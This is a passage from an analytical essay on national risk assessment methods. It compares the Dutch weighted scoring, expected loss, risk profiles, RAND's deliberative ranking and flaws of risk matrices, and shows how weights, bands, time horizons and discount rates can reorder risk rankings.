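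The price of a death depends on the range of the scales as much as on the weights. If the analysts let E for costs begin at €500 billion, raised the other cost limits in proportion and kept the weights the same, the price of a death would rise tenfold to €50 million. An official who sets weights by asking citizens "how important is the economy compared with human life?" therefore learns very little. She would have to ask them to compare specific costs with specific numbers of deaths.

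Nobody can calculate a price for the criteria without natural units, but they still involve trade-offs. A scenario gets an E for international position if most of the hostile reactions on a list occur, from hate campaigns to cancelled trade agreements. If all criteria have equal weights, this counts the same as more than 10,000 deaths. A diplomat might accept that if she believes such isolation would leave the country without allies in a war, but then she is partly counting the deaths in that war.

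The tripling from letter to letter is also a value judgement, although the designers correctly describe the factor of 3 as a methodological choice. Deaths rise tenfold at each step while their value rises threefold, so the value grows roughly with the square root of the number of deaths. Ten disasters with 1,000 deaths each would together count more than three times as much as one disaster with 10,000. Somebody who thinks that each death matters equally would use a factor of 10. Somebody who fears one national catastrophe more than the same number of deaths in scattered accidents would use a factor above 10.

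### Expected loss as the simpler rival

Analysts can also put risks on one scale without using letters and criteria. They choose one unit, usually deaths or money, and calculate the expected loss. This is easy for the river flood, where a 1% to 5% chance of losing €12 billion over five years gives an expected loss of €120 million to €600 million.

RIVM also describes a worst-case flood from the sea that covers 4,340 km² of the most crowded part of the country, kills more than 10,000 people and costs €121 billion. By the 2012 tables it gets an E on at least five criteria, so its impact score is above 37, more than twice that of the river flood if the criteria without figures are again set at A. But its probability is less than 1 in 100,000 per year, so its expected loss over five years is at most about €6 million. The river flood's expected loss is at least 20 times as large. The rankings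 differ because the Dutch score measures how bad an event would be if it happened, and readers of the diagram have to weigh that against its likelihood themselves, while an expected loss already combines the two.

Expected loss is appealing because a finance ministry can use it directly. If a stronger dike removed the whole risk of the river flood, it would prevent an expected €120 million to €600 million of damage over five years, which the ministry could compare with the cost of the dike. Expected losses also have no top band, and they can be added together, so the total can include separate causes of a similar blackout.

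A single unit leaves out whatever it doesn't measure. If analysts count only deaths, the river flood is recorded as 5 to 24 expected deaths, and its €12 billion in damage is left out. If they count money, they need a price for a life. At the €5 million implied by the Dutch tables, about 475 deaths would add only €2.4 billion to the €12 billion in damage. Damage to democratic institutions or to trust in government has no accepted price, so analysts may enter zero. The Dutch weighted sum at least includes these harms, though the weight it gives them is hard to justify.

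Two risks with the same expected loss may not be equally bad. A country may recover from ten bad floods over a century but not from one that destroys its economic centre. Van der Horst and colleagues give a similar reason for not multiplying the two Dutch scores. They write that likelihood and impact do not always weigh equally in people's experience of risk, and that a single number draws attention away from both. The two estimates of expected loss may also differ in uncertainty. The €6 million for the sea flood depends on a probability that no historical record can confirm, and the figure alone does not show this.

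Another difficulty is that one flood scenario accounts for only part of the expected loss from flooding, which also includes milder, more frequent floods and worse, rarer ones. RIVM likewise describes risks as taking many forms, from likely and minor to unlikely and severe. Calculating the total expected loss requires estimates for the whole range, and for many threats nobody has them.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand who study catastrophic risks, still prefer this kind of comparison. They recommend that governments list risks by expected consequence, under assumptions agreed in advance, instead of placing them in a risk matrix. Two planners can read opposite priorities into a matrix that puts the sea flood at the top of one column and the river flood somewhat lower in another, whereas a list requires its compilers to rank them. The ranking then depends heavily on the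 agreed assumptions, whose effect Boyd and Wilson have shown with numbers. If the sea flood were 100 times as likely as the Dutch analysts think, its expected damage would be about €600 million, level with the highest estimate for the river flood.

Expected loss seems better than the weighted sum for dividing money between risks that mainly kill people and destroy property, because it uses probability and its exchange rate is explicit. The weighted sum is less likely to leave out the main harm when that harm is political or ecological.

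### Trying other weights

Critics can fairly call weights of one tenth or one eleventh arbitrary. The defenders' best reply is that analysts can score the scenarios under several sets of weights, publish all the results and report which scenarios keep their rank. If a flood ranks near the top both for people who care most about nature and for people who care most about money, the two groups can agree to prepare for it without first agreeing on values.

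The Dutch made such tests a standard part of the assessment. According to van der Horst and colleagues, the analysts recalculate the scores with the experts' lower and upper estimates, with four other weight profiles, and with equal weights for the interests instead of the criteria. When the ten criteria have equal weights, physical safety gets 30% of the total because it has three criteria, while nature gets 10% because it has one. Giving each of the five interests 20% instead doubles nature's weight and lowers the weight of deaths, one of the physical safety criteria, from 10% to under 7%.

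They also vary the numbers behind the letters. One version is linear, with A as 1 and E as 5, and another multiplies by 10 at each step. Two invented scenarios illustrate the possible effect. One is catastrophic on a single criterion and limited on the other nine, such as a crash that destroys one sector of the economy. The other is serious on all ten.

| Value of the letters | One E and nine As | Ten Cs |
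|---|---|---|
| Linear (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Tripling (1, 3, 9, 27, 81) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Tenfold (1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000) | 1,000.9 | 100.0 |

Under the standard rule, the two disasters tie. The linear scale puts the broad disaster first, and the tenfold scale puts the concentrated one first by a wide margin. A reader who sees only the standard diagram would conclude that the two are equally bad, but their order depends entirely on the choice of scale, which the scenario data cannot determine.

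The designers of the four weight profiles meant them to reflect the diversity of values in Dutch society, but the justice ministry's research centre, WODC, could not confirm that they do. The 2012 guide reports this and keeps the profiles as a way to spot scenarios that would matter more or less to people with particular values. This is some evidence that inspection works, since WODC checked a claim and the designers withdrew it. WODC's finding also limits what the tests can show, because a ranking that holds up under all four profiles might not hold up under the one that most citizens would choose.

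RIVM reports in a footnote that earlier tests with various weighting profiles found the scoring robust enough to base the diagram on equal weights. The footnote doesn't state how many scenarios changed places, and the finding comes from the analysts who run the method. All the profiles also use the same letter scores, so if the experts have misjudged how long a power failure would last, changing the weights won't correct the error.

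Splitting or adding criteria can change the weights even when nobody intends to change them. When the analysts split the economic criterion in two for 2016, the economy's share under equal weights rose from 10% to 18%, and the share of deaths fell from 10% to 9%. The 2019 assessment, which the same network of analysts compiled for NCTV, added the sixth interest, the international legal order, and two more territorial criteria. That makes 17 criteria, counting the four headings under the new interest. If all 17 had equal weights, the legal order would have almost 24% of the total and deaths less than 6%. If the six interests had equal weights instead, deaths would still have about 6%. The new criteria were presumably added because the Netherlands depends on international rules, not because deaths had become less important, but adding them still lowers the weight of deaths.

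Later editions also corrected omissions. In 2012 the scoring rules excluded damage to digital space from the territorial criterion. By 2016 the criterion included the digital environment, and in 2019 the digital domain became a separate criterion. The 2019 edition left out the Kingdom's Caribbean territories, but the network's 2022 assessment refers to risks to the whole Kingdom of the Netherlands. In RIVM's description of the method, the newest interest now also includes the stability of states near the Kingdom and the European Union. So the owners of the method do revise it, at least when something is missing from the list. It is less clear whether anyone has revised the implied price of a death, or the small share of the river flood's score that comes from deaths.

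For some pairs of scenarios, the weights don't affect which ranks higher on impact. The sea flood covers more land than the river flood, kills more people, leaves more of them without water and costs ten times as much. If it is also at least as bad on the remaining criteria, as seems likely, no set of weights can rank the river flood above it. Trying other weights is informative when each scenario is worse in some respect. A severe influenza pandemic makes very large numbers of people ill and kills many, but the disruption passes, whereas a nuclear disaster may make part of the country uninhabitable for years. Analysts can't say which is worse until somebody decides how many deaths the loss of that land is equal to, but they can publish both rankings to show a minister that she has to make that decision.

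## The case for comparing risks without adding them up

A minister who receives two rankings of the same disasters still has to choose between totals that someone else calculated. Analysts could instead give her separate estimates of deaths, financial losses and damage to nature. They would compare the risks on each kind of harm and let people with the authority to do so decide how much weight each harm gets.

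Supporters of this middle position agree with critics that weights are value judgements and with defenders that governments need a common method. For the Dutch river flood, the minister would see the deaths in a separate column, without having to work them out from a formula.

### Risk profiles

Dutch environmental policy in the early 1990s relied heavily on numerical limits. The government set the highest tolerable chance of being killed by a nearby industrial plant at one in a million per year, and it wanted equal limits for equal effects, whatever the source. The Health Council of the Netherlands objected in *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) that an individual's chance of death often describes a risk poorly. Its committee, which included Vlek, preferred a risk profile, which scores a risk on a set of attributes.

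The committee listed ten attributes from Vlek's earlier work. Four describe the damage: how deadly it is, how large an area it covers, how many people it affects and when it appears. Another is how probable the event is, or how unclear its probability is. The other five are whether anybody seems able to manage the consequences, how familiar they are, whether people chose to be exposed, what benefits the activity brings and whether someone intends harm. A leak from a chemical plant and a deliberate poisoning could make the same number of people ill and still differ on most of those five.

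The list is only a starting point. The Health Council also mapped 44 factors along the path from a human need to the final damage, including staff training and the quality of instructions, and advised choosing those that matter to the problem. A good selection is complete, short, practical, easy to analyse and free of overlap. These requirements conflict, since each attribute added for completeness makes the profile longer and overlap more likely. The committee wanted analysts to consult the authority responsible for the decision when making the selection, and that authority should represent the people affected.

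One of its examples compares four routes for an oil pipeline through the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal sea in the north of the country. The profile has six attributes: disturbance of seals, disturbance of birds, loss of summer birds, loss of salt-marsh plants, loss of sea-bed animals, and cloudier water. Analysts scored the two kinds of disturbance from negligible to serious and measured the rest. A reader can see which route is worst for seals and which for the sea bed. But unless one route is best on every attribute, somebody still has to decide how much seals matter compared with sea-bed animals.

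The committee did not forbid totals. It thought weights could help with some problems if analysts explained them, but warned that a single risk figure can leave people with more questions than they had before. Even so, in an annex to the same report, a committee member, Clarenburg, proposed ranking environmental problems by adding up scores of 0 to 5 for severity, scale and irreparability. He cautioned that a 5 is not five times as bad as a 1. Adding the scores, however, treats every step as equally large.

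A profile can influence its readers even without a total, so its designers keep some of the power that the method is supposed to give those readers. The Health Council describes an experiment by Hester and colleagues in which people chose a route for a power line, knowing the costs and the possible cancer risk. They were more willing to pay for a route that exposed fewer people when they saw the extra cost per electricity user than when they saw the much larger total cost. They also mistook the upper limit of the cancer risk for its most probable value.

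### From summary sheets to a ranking

In the United States, researchers have combined the profile with the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, a procedure in which groups of people rank risks. They developed the method for health and safety and later adapted it to the environment and homeland security. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) sets out the three reasons for disagreement about priorities on which the method is based. People may define a risk differently, be misinformed about its effects, or truly disagree about how serious those effects are. The method should remove the disagreements about definitions and facts and keep those about values.

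The organisers choose the attributes and write a summary sheet for each hazard in the same format. In the version that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used for homeland security, groups of 8 to 20 people then met for five or six hours. The workshop steps appear in RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*:

1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone.
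2. The organisers calculate a second ranking for each participant, based on how he or she ranked the attributes.
3. The participant compares the two and revises the ranking.
4. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant gives a final ranking, which may differ from the group's.

The calculated ranking does aggregate, but it uses the participant's own priorities and serves only as a check on them. Someone who says that deaths matter most and then ranks a rarely fatal hazard first has to change the priority or the ranking, or find a reason for the difference.

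### The American assessment of 2018

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned Willis and colleagues at RAND to do the part of this process that comes before any ranking. They described 28 threats and hazards, including nuclear terrorism, cyberattacks, drug trafficking, mass migration, hurricanes, volcanoes, animal disease and industrial accidents.

The list included only dangers that the department has a leading or major supporting role in reducing. Counterfeit goods were added after the customs service argued that the department had such a role, while heatwaves failed the screening. The list therefore reflects the department's duties as well as the dangers to the country.

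Each sheet covers the same kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | How the sheet records it |
|---|---|
| Deaths | average per year; most in one episode |
| Injuries and illnesses | average per year; most in one episode |
| Economic damage | dollars per year on average; most in one episode |
| Loss of public confidence in safety | low to high, by how many of four fear-raising features apply |
| Disrupted infrastructure | low to high, by customers affected and duration |
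| Environmental damage | low to high, by area and time needed to repair it |
| Disrupted functions of government | low to high, by people affected and duration |

The sheets record both the yearly average and the worst episode, so a reader can tell a steady loss from a rare catastrophe with the same expected loss. The analysts also left the value of lives out of economic damage to avoid counting deaths twice. The Dutch criteria double-count deaths to a small extent.

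The analysts gave low, best and high estimates of each hazard's deaths, injuries and economic damage. They also stated how often the hazard occurs, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are. To rate precision, they counted the powers of ten between the low and high yearly estimates for each type of harm and added the counts. If deaths range from tens to thousands, injuries from hundreds to thousands, and damage has no range, the total is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which counts as medium. The analysts chose the cut-offs to spread the hazards across the ratings, so a "high" rating means that a hazard's estimates are precise compared with those for the others. Those estimates may still be wrong, and Willis and colleagues warn against confusing precision with accuracy.

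The definitions matter as much as the estimates. The sheet on drug trafficking leaves out the effects of drug use, so a reader who assumed it included overdose deaths would be ranking a different problem. Analysts can also merge very different events in one row, even when they keep the harms separate. The entry for accidental infrastructure failure covers 15 kinds of event, from a telephone outage to a failure at a nuclear plant.

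Willis and colleagues concluded that the sheets could show which dangers kill the most people, which might do the most economic damage and which were too poorly understood to decide what to do about them, but they did not name a greatest risk. The data on many of the cyber threats were so thin that the analysts entered some impacts as unknown. To rank the risks, the department's leaders would have to judge how much each kind of harm matters. To spend money well, they would also need to know what the department was already doing, what gaps remained and what new measures would cost and achieve.

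The department did not publish the sheets. Outsiders can examine the method but cannot check the figures, although they can check those for the Dutch flood. Citizens who are supposed to have a say in the trade-off cannot see what they would gain and give up.

### What people did when they ranked the risks

RAND had already tested the ranking step in a dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), and Lundberg and Willis (2016) presented the approach in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*. In the workshops, 26 members of the public ranked ten hazards, eight of them in Pittsburgh and two groups of nine in Los Angeles. The organisers recruited them online or through parent-teacher associations, so they do not represent the American population.

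Agreement within each group rose. RAND measured it by the average correlation between participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in Pittsburgh, and from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the two Los Angeles groups. In earlier studies of members of the public that used the same method, agreement ended even higher, rising from 0.39 to 0.87 for environmental risks and from 0.59 to 0.86 for health and safety risks.

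People's rankings may converge because they have learned the same facts or because they want to get along. RAND found that participants' final rankings followed the group's ranking about twice as closely as their own first ranking, with coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36. The group strongly influenced participants, though they did not simply give up their own opinions. A stricter test would be whether groups that had never met each other ranked the risks in the same order, since a persuasive member can sway only their own group.

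*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the workshops with a 2013 national survey. In the survey, 528 people, selected and weighted to represent the country, ranked the same hazards after seeing a short description and a table of data. The two methods gave very different average ranks, as RAND's figures show. A lower number means greater concern.

| Hazard | Workshops | Survey |
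|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornado | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic industrial accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyberattack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Workshop rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with the average number of deaths per year, while survey rankings had a correlation of only 0.35. Survey respondents also tended to rank a hazard higher if they had been exposed to it. RAND interprets the gap as the difference between slow and fast thinking. This is plausible, but the workshop and survey also involved different people, and the workshop sample was tiny.

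The survey respondents' greater concern about terrorism was not obviously a mistake. The Dutch list includes harmful intent as a legitimate attribute of a risk, and a person may reasonably find a bombing worse than a storm that kills as many people. The correlation would be the same whether the workshops brought out participants' considered values or five hours with tables of deaths taught them to rank by deaths.

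The low ranking of cyberattacks also shows how much the results depend on the descriptions participants are given. Participants judged cyberattacks as RAND described them more than a decade ago, so it would be unwise to use their ranking to judge the danger now.

The participants were fairly satisfied. When RAND asked how strongly they would approve of an organisation such as the department using the rankings, their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. However, *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical difficulty the department had with the method when officials set priorities among cross-border threats such as terrorism, smuggling and invasive species. The officials had too little time for methods that score and weight many attributes. They considered deliberative ranking, but a ranking alone does not show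 how much greater one risk is than the next.

### Planning by shared consequences

A government can sometimes avoid ranking risks by preparing for effects that many of them share. British emergency planners already partly do this, and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended changes that would have them do more of it.

The Academy reviewed the method behind the 2019 edition of Britain's classified assessment, using 17 case studies and interviews with users and with public and private bodies that manage large risks. It advised planners to consider several scenarios for each risk, because different versions may call for different capabilities. A one-day nationwide blackout and a month-long blackout in one city might get the same impact score, but hospitals need batteries for the first and regular fuel deliveries for the second.

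The Royal Academy of Engineering also wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. It favours "least-regrets" choices, which turn out tolerably well in many possible futures. Its examples include the operator of Britain's electricity system, which described four routes to 2050 and uses them to look for investments it is unlikely to regret. The routes differ in how fast the country decarbonises and how much society changes. According to the Academy, the government adopted many of the review's recommendations in the 2021/22 cycle.

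For example, suppose a town's waterworks has no backup generator. In this invented case, a power cut of more than a day would cost £5 million in water tankers and closed businesses, and a generator would cost £50,000 a year. The generator would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a cut is at least £50,000 / £5 million, or 1%.

| Cause of the power cut | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year |
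|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.6% | 2% |
| Equipment failure | 0.4% | 1% |
| Cyberattack | 0.1% | 3% |
| Solar storm | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| All causes | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The experts cannot rank these four causes, because a cyberattack may be the most likely or tie for the least likely. But even the lowest estimates add up to 1.2%, so the town should buy the generator. The planner does add here, but she needs no exchange rate because these are all chances of the same event, a town without water. She also doesn't need to put a price on illness, because the savings in money already cover the generator's cost and any illness prevented is a further gain.

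The planner needs to know only whether the total likelihood is above 1%, which is much easier than estimating the likelihood of each cause accurately. But she still has to consider likelihood, because otherwise she could justify a generator against any hazard, however unlikely. This is a reason to read the Academy's advice as a shift of emphasis, which is also how the Academy words it.

The generator must also survive the event that cuts the power. If it stands in the cellar and half of the storms flood the building, the lowest estimate for storms in which it would help falls to 0.3%, the total falls to 0.9%, and it is no longer clearly worth buying. Putting it on higher ground might make it worth buying again. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends bringing the owners of different risks together to find such interdependencies, since a power company may know nothing about the cellar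 and the waterworks may know little about the grid.

The American sheets would help with a first search. A planner can read down the infrastructure column and pick out every hazard that might interrupt services for more than a million customers for over a week, because these are all rated "high". She would then have to check which services each one might interrupt, because the column covers air travel as well as electricity.

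### Does this only postpone the trade-off?

A finance minister who asks how to divide £1 billion may find an answer in seven columns evasive. She will still have to weigh deaths against damage to nature, and if she does so in her head, nobody will be able to inspect the weights. She could also choose the column that favours the programme she already wanted.

The objection holds for dividing a budget between risks. Even the Health Council uses costs per year of life saved to illustrate how measures can be compared. In 1993 dollars, these were $3,100 for chlorinating drinking water, $29,000 for banning asbestos in brakes and $2.6 million for controlling radioactive emissions from industrial coal boilers. Such a list is useful because every entry gives the cost of the same benefit. If one programme saves lives and another saves a coastline, somebody must decide how much one benefit is worth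 relative to the other.

Postponing the choice does have some value. By the time the minister chooses, she may know what each programme costs and how much harm it prevents, and she can drop any option that is worse than another on every count. She still has to choose among the remaining options, and the defenders' demand for openness applies to that choice, so she should publish the exchange rate she used.

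Leaving the choice to those entitled to make it also assumes that people agree on who they are. RAND's workshops used members of the public, while Willis and colleagues expected the department's leaders to set priorities. The Health Council notes that no procedure can guarantee a rational joint decision, decisiveness and equal participation at once. A minister can decide quickly but may give little weight to people who object, while a search for consensus can take too long.

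The objection is much weaker when a government builds capacities that are useful in many emergencies. The town can buy its generator without deciding whether storms are worse than cyberattacks. The objection applies again only when good projects compete for the same money, for example if the town can afford either the generator or an isolation ward. The town then faces another budget decision, but a smaller one between two projects with known costs.

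The objection holds in part for decisions about whether to permit an activity. A regulator can set separate limits on the chance of death and on the loss of habitat, and refuse an industrial plant that exceeds either. She then doesn't have to weigh deaths against lost habitat, or rank the plant against floods or epidemics. But she still has to decide how strict each limit should be, and that depends partly on the activity's benefits. The Health Council points out that in radiotherapy, the expected benefit determines how much radiation a patient may receive, while staff, who are not being treated, have fixed limits.

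## Does the ranking survive a change of assumptions?

A finance ministry dividing a budget needs a ranking of risks, though a regulator who sets a separate limit for each risk can manage without one. The ranking depends partly on choices that no study of floods or epidemics can settle: how wide the bands are, how much weight each harm gets, which scenario represents each risk and how many years are counted. The ministry can learn something about the country from the order of two risks if that order holds under every reasonable choice, but if another reasonable choice would reverse it, the order comes from the method.

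### Pairs that a matrix puts in the wrong order

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox examined how often a risk matrix puts two risks in the right order, taking expected loss as the correct measure. He found that a typical matrix may be able to compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs correctly and unambiguously. The other pairs share a category, or fall in categories that overlap so much that either risk could be the larger.

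The first problem is the width of the bands. Suppose officials use the bands below and assign any value on a boundary to the higher band.

| Band | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001–0.01% | 1–10 |
| 2 | 0.01–0.1% | 10–100 |
| 3 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 1–10% | 1,000–10,000 |
| 5 | 10–100% | 10,000–100,000 |

Suppose officials score each risk by multiplying its band numbers for likelihood and deaths. Risk X has a likelihood of 0.9% and would kill 900 people. Both values fall in band 3, so X scores 9. Risk Y has a likelihood of 10% and would kill 10 people, which puts it in bands 5 and 2, so it scores 10 and ranks above X. But the expected loss is 0.009 × 900 = 8.1 deaths from X and 0.10 × 10 = 1 death from Y. The scores ignore where values fall within their bands, and X is near the top of its bands while Y is at the bottom of its bands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using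 Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and repeats an example from Cox and colleagues, in which a grid from an American military standard ranks two possible fuel leaks in the wrong order.

Risks in the same cell can differ even more. One risk in X's cell might have a 0.1% likelihood and kill 100 people, while another might have a 0.99% likelihood and kill 990. Their expected losses are 0.1 and 9.8 deaths, almost a hundredfold difference. The British bands are narrower, each starting roughly five times higher than the last, but two risks in one of the middle cells can still differ about 25-fold.

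Multiplying the band numbers also distorts the ranking. Each band in the table is a power of ten, so the band numbers behave like exponents, and multiplying likelihood by impact means adding them. A risk in likelihood band 1 and impact band 5 has an expected loss between 0.1 and 10 deaths, and so does a risk in band 3 on both. Multiplying the band numbers gives the first a score of 5 and the second a score of 9, which ranks the rare catastrophe below the moderate risk although nothing in the data supports this. Adding them gives both a 6. X still ranks below Y when the band numbers are added, with 6 against 7.

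The direction of the numbering can also reverse the ranking. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a review of 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. Some users give the worst band the highest number, and others give it the lowest. On a five-band scale where 5 is worst, a risk in band 3 for both likelihood and impact scores 9, and a risk in likelihood band 4 and impact band 2 scores 8, so the first risk ranks higher. If 1 is the worst band, the second risk's bands become 2 and 4. The scores are still 9 and 8, but the lower score is now more serious, so the second risk ranks higher.

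The British register doesn't print such products, so these two faults don't affect it. But its readers still compare positions by eye, and the width of the bands misleads them in the same way.

The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's harshest finding in plain terms, notes that a matrix can do worse than a random order when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. It adds that such lists are quite common. Suppose a matrix rates both the chance of a disaster and the share of a town's property it destroys as "low" below 50% and "high" above. A fire with a 40% chance of destroying 40% of the property is low on both counts, with an expected loss of 16% of the property. A hailstorm with a 70% chance of destroying 10% and a dam failure with a 10% chance of destroying 70% are each high on one count, with an expected loss of 7%. The matrix ranks the fire below both,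 although its expected loss is more than twice that of either, so it gets both comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get each right half the time.

National lists probably have this pattern, since they include both frequent storms and rare nuclear accidents. Cox's result doesn't prove that any particular national matrix is worse than chance, because that depends on where the risks lie within their bands, which a published matrix doesn't show.

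He also defined a minimum requirement that a matrix can still meet, which he called weak consistency: every risk in the top category (red) should have a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom category (green). This means no red cell can share an edge with a green cell, so a middle category has to separate them. If a green cell in likelihood band 2 shared an edge with a red cell in band 3, a green risk just below 0.1% that kills 999 people would have an expected loss of almost 1 death. That is about ten times the expected loss of a red risk at exactly 0.1% that kills 100, which is 0.1 deaths.

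With tenfold bands, readers can compare two risks by adding each risk's two band numbers. If the sums differ by two or more, the risk with the larger sum always has at least as large an expected loss. If they differ by one or not at all, as with X and Y, the grid doesn't show which expected loss is larger. The rule fails for a band without an upper or lower limit, but it shows that a matrix can sort risks roughly even when it can't rank those with similar sums.

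Threats to a country can differ by several orders of magnitude, and a ranking by categories may hide that difference. For this reason, *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* rejects the defence some people give for such rankings, that they need little data and are easy to follow, so decision-makers are more likely to use them in a crisis.

Analysts can reduce these errors by recording numbers instead of bands. Swiss experts may give a specific value for each harm, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026). If they give only a class, the office uses a middle value, such as 550 deaths for the class from 300 to 1,000. Each class limit is roughly three times the one below it, so the middle value is wrong by a factor of at most about 1.8 if the class has both a lower and an upper limit. An error of that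 size is much less likely to reverse the order of X and Y, but the experts may have chosen the wrong class.

### Weights and the length of a scale

A weighted sum of scores avoids the matrix's problem with neighbouring cells, but it requires choosing weights. For example, on scales from 0 to 1, risk P might score 0.8 for deaths and 0.2 for economic damage, while risk Q scores 0.3 for deaths and 0.6 for economic damage.

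| Choice | P | Q | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | P |
| Weights of 0.4 for deaths and 0.6 for damage | 0.44 | 0.48 | Q |
| Equal weights, with the top of the scale for deaths doubled | 0.30 | 0.375 | Q |

The ranking changes when the weight on deaths falls below 4/9, or about 0.44. Two reasonable people could easily choose weights on either side of that threshold, such as 0.5 and 0.4.

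The last row keeps the weights the same but changes the scale for deaths. Suppose that analysts add a worse pandemic to their list and double the number of deaths needed for a full score of 1. P's score for deaths then falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and Q's falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Q now ranks as worse than P, even though the estimates for both risks have not changed. Analysts could restore the old order by making the weight on deaths twice the weight on damage, but they might not notice the problem, because extending a scale looks like a technical matter.

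In Switzerland, analysts convert 12 kinds of harm into francs and add them up, so the franc value assigned to each harm acts as its weight. The Federal Office for Civil Protection changes these values from time to time. Its *National risk analysis report* (2020) raised the value of preventing a death from CHF 5 million to CHF 6 million, avoiding an injury or illness from CHF 400,000 to CHF 500,000, and a person's day without disrupted public order from CHF 300 to CHF 500. The current edition counts a death as CHF 7.4 million.

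These changes may matter less than how experts judge harm to Switzerland's reputation abroad. In a scenario with 5,500 deaths, raising the value of a death from CHF 6 million to CHF 7.4 million adds CHF 7.7 billion to the total. The same experts also have to put the harm to reputation into one of eight classes. Harm they judge to be "lasting, severe and even irreversible" counts as CHF 87 billion, while significant damage over several months counts as CHF 27 billion. The choice between these two classes changes the total by CHF 60 billion, almost eight times as much as the higher value per death does. A test of how firm the Swiss ranking is should therefore vary the judgements about reputation and trust before the value of a death.

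### Scenario, horizon and discount rate

In a March 2023 paper, Boyd and Wilson, the New Zealand researchers who prefer a list by expected loss, tested the choices made before scoring and weighting. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied four assumptions: the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the annual discount rate (0% or 3%), and the decision rule that turns the estimates into an order of priority. The priorities changed in 7 of 8 analyses.

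They also plotted the six risks on a matrix. Risks B, D and F all fell in the highest-priority region at the upper right, although D's expected deaths were 20 times B's. Listing the risks by expected loss would have shown this difference, which the coloured region hid.

Boyd and Wilson's constructed set shows how sensible-looking assumptions can reorder a list, but not how often this happens to real lists. They chose six risks that would illustrate the problem, and six others with wider gaps between them might have kept their order in every analysis. The figure of 7 out of 8 is therefore not an error rate for national risk assessments. A country also doesn't choose its assumptions at random. It may have good reasons to settle on one time horizon and one discount rate, and then only the order under that pair matters to it.

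A longer time horizon can change the order of two risks only if the expected yearly losses from at least one of them grow or shrink over time. If both stay constant, a 50-year horizon multiplies both by 50. The same is true of discounting, which counts future losses for less than present ones, because it reduces constant losses by the same factor. In the following invented example, heatwaves are expected to cause 20 deaths in the first year and 4% more in each later year, while a dam is expected to cause 50 deaths every year.

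| Period and discount rate | Heatwaves | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | 20 | 50 |
| 50 years, no discounting | 3,053 | 2,500 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% | 1,279 | 1,325 |

The dam ranks above the heatwaves over one year and below them over 50 years, but applying a 3% discount rate to the 50-year comparison puts the dam slightly ahead again. At that rate, a death in the fiftieth year counts for less than a quarter of a death now. Whether future deaths should count for less is a question about what we owe people in the future, and data about dams and heatwaves don't help answer it.

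Most assessments look only a few years ahead. *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers* found that registers for public health emergencies most often use a five-year horizon, as the British and Dutch methods do for accidents and natural hazards, while some use or recommend 10 to 25 years. According to Kevin Kohler's comparison of national assessments, as summarised by Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission advises a horizon of ideally at least 25 to 35 years. The choice hardly matters for most storms and rail accidents, but it does for risks that climate change or new technology is altering, because a short horizon systematically ranks growing risks lower relative to steady ones.

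The choice of scenario can reorder risks even within one year. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection sketches each hazard at three levels of intensity and compares only the middle one, called "major". For a shortage of electricity, the major scenario has 30% less power and 12 weeks of restrictions. The extreme one has 40% less power, 16 weeks of restrictions and four weeks in which operators shut down parts of the grid. The office acknowledges that scenario writers have some freedom in setting causes and consequences, and that this affects both the damage and the likelihood. It also notes that the effects of a power failure grow faster with its length than those of a forest fire grow with its size. So if the office compared extreme scenarios instead, the damage from a power failure would probably increase more than the damage from a forest fire.

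Comparing every hazard at the same level is still better than letting each ministry choose its own. But "major" has no common measure across hazards. The office defines it partly by a list of features, such as affecting a wide area or needing help from other cantons, and an event must have several of them. An avalanche winter and a chemical attack can both qualify even if one is more extreme for its kind than the other.

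### When governments estimate the same risk differently

In *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (Center for Security Studies, Zurich, 2023), Kohler compared nine European countries' assessments, and figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re, for electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. He found noteworthy differences in likelihood and impact, even though the countries' exposure to these dangers is correlated. If assessments mostly recorded facts about the world, neighbouring countries should arrive at similar figures for the dangers they share.

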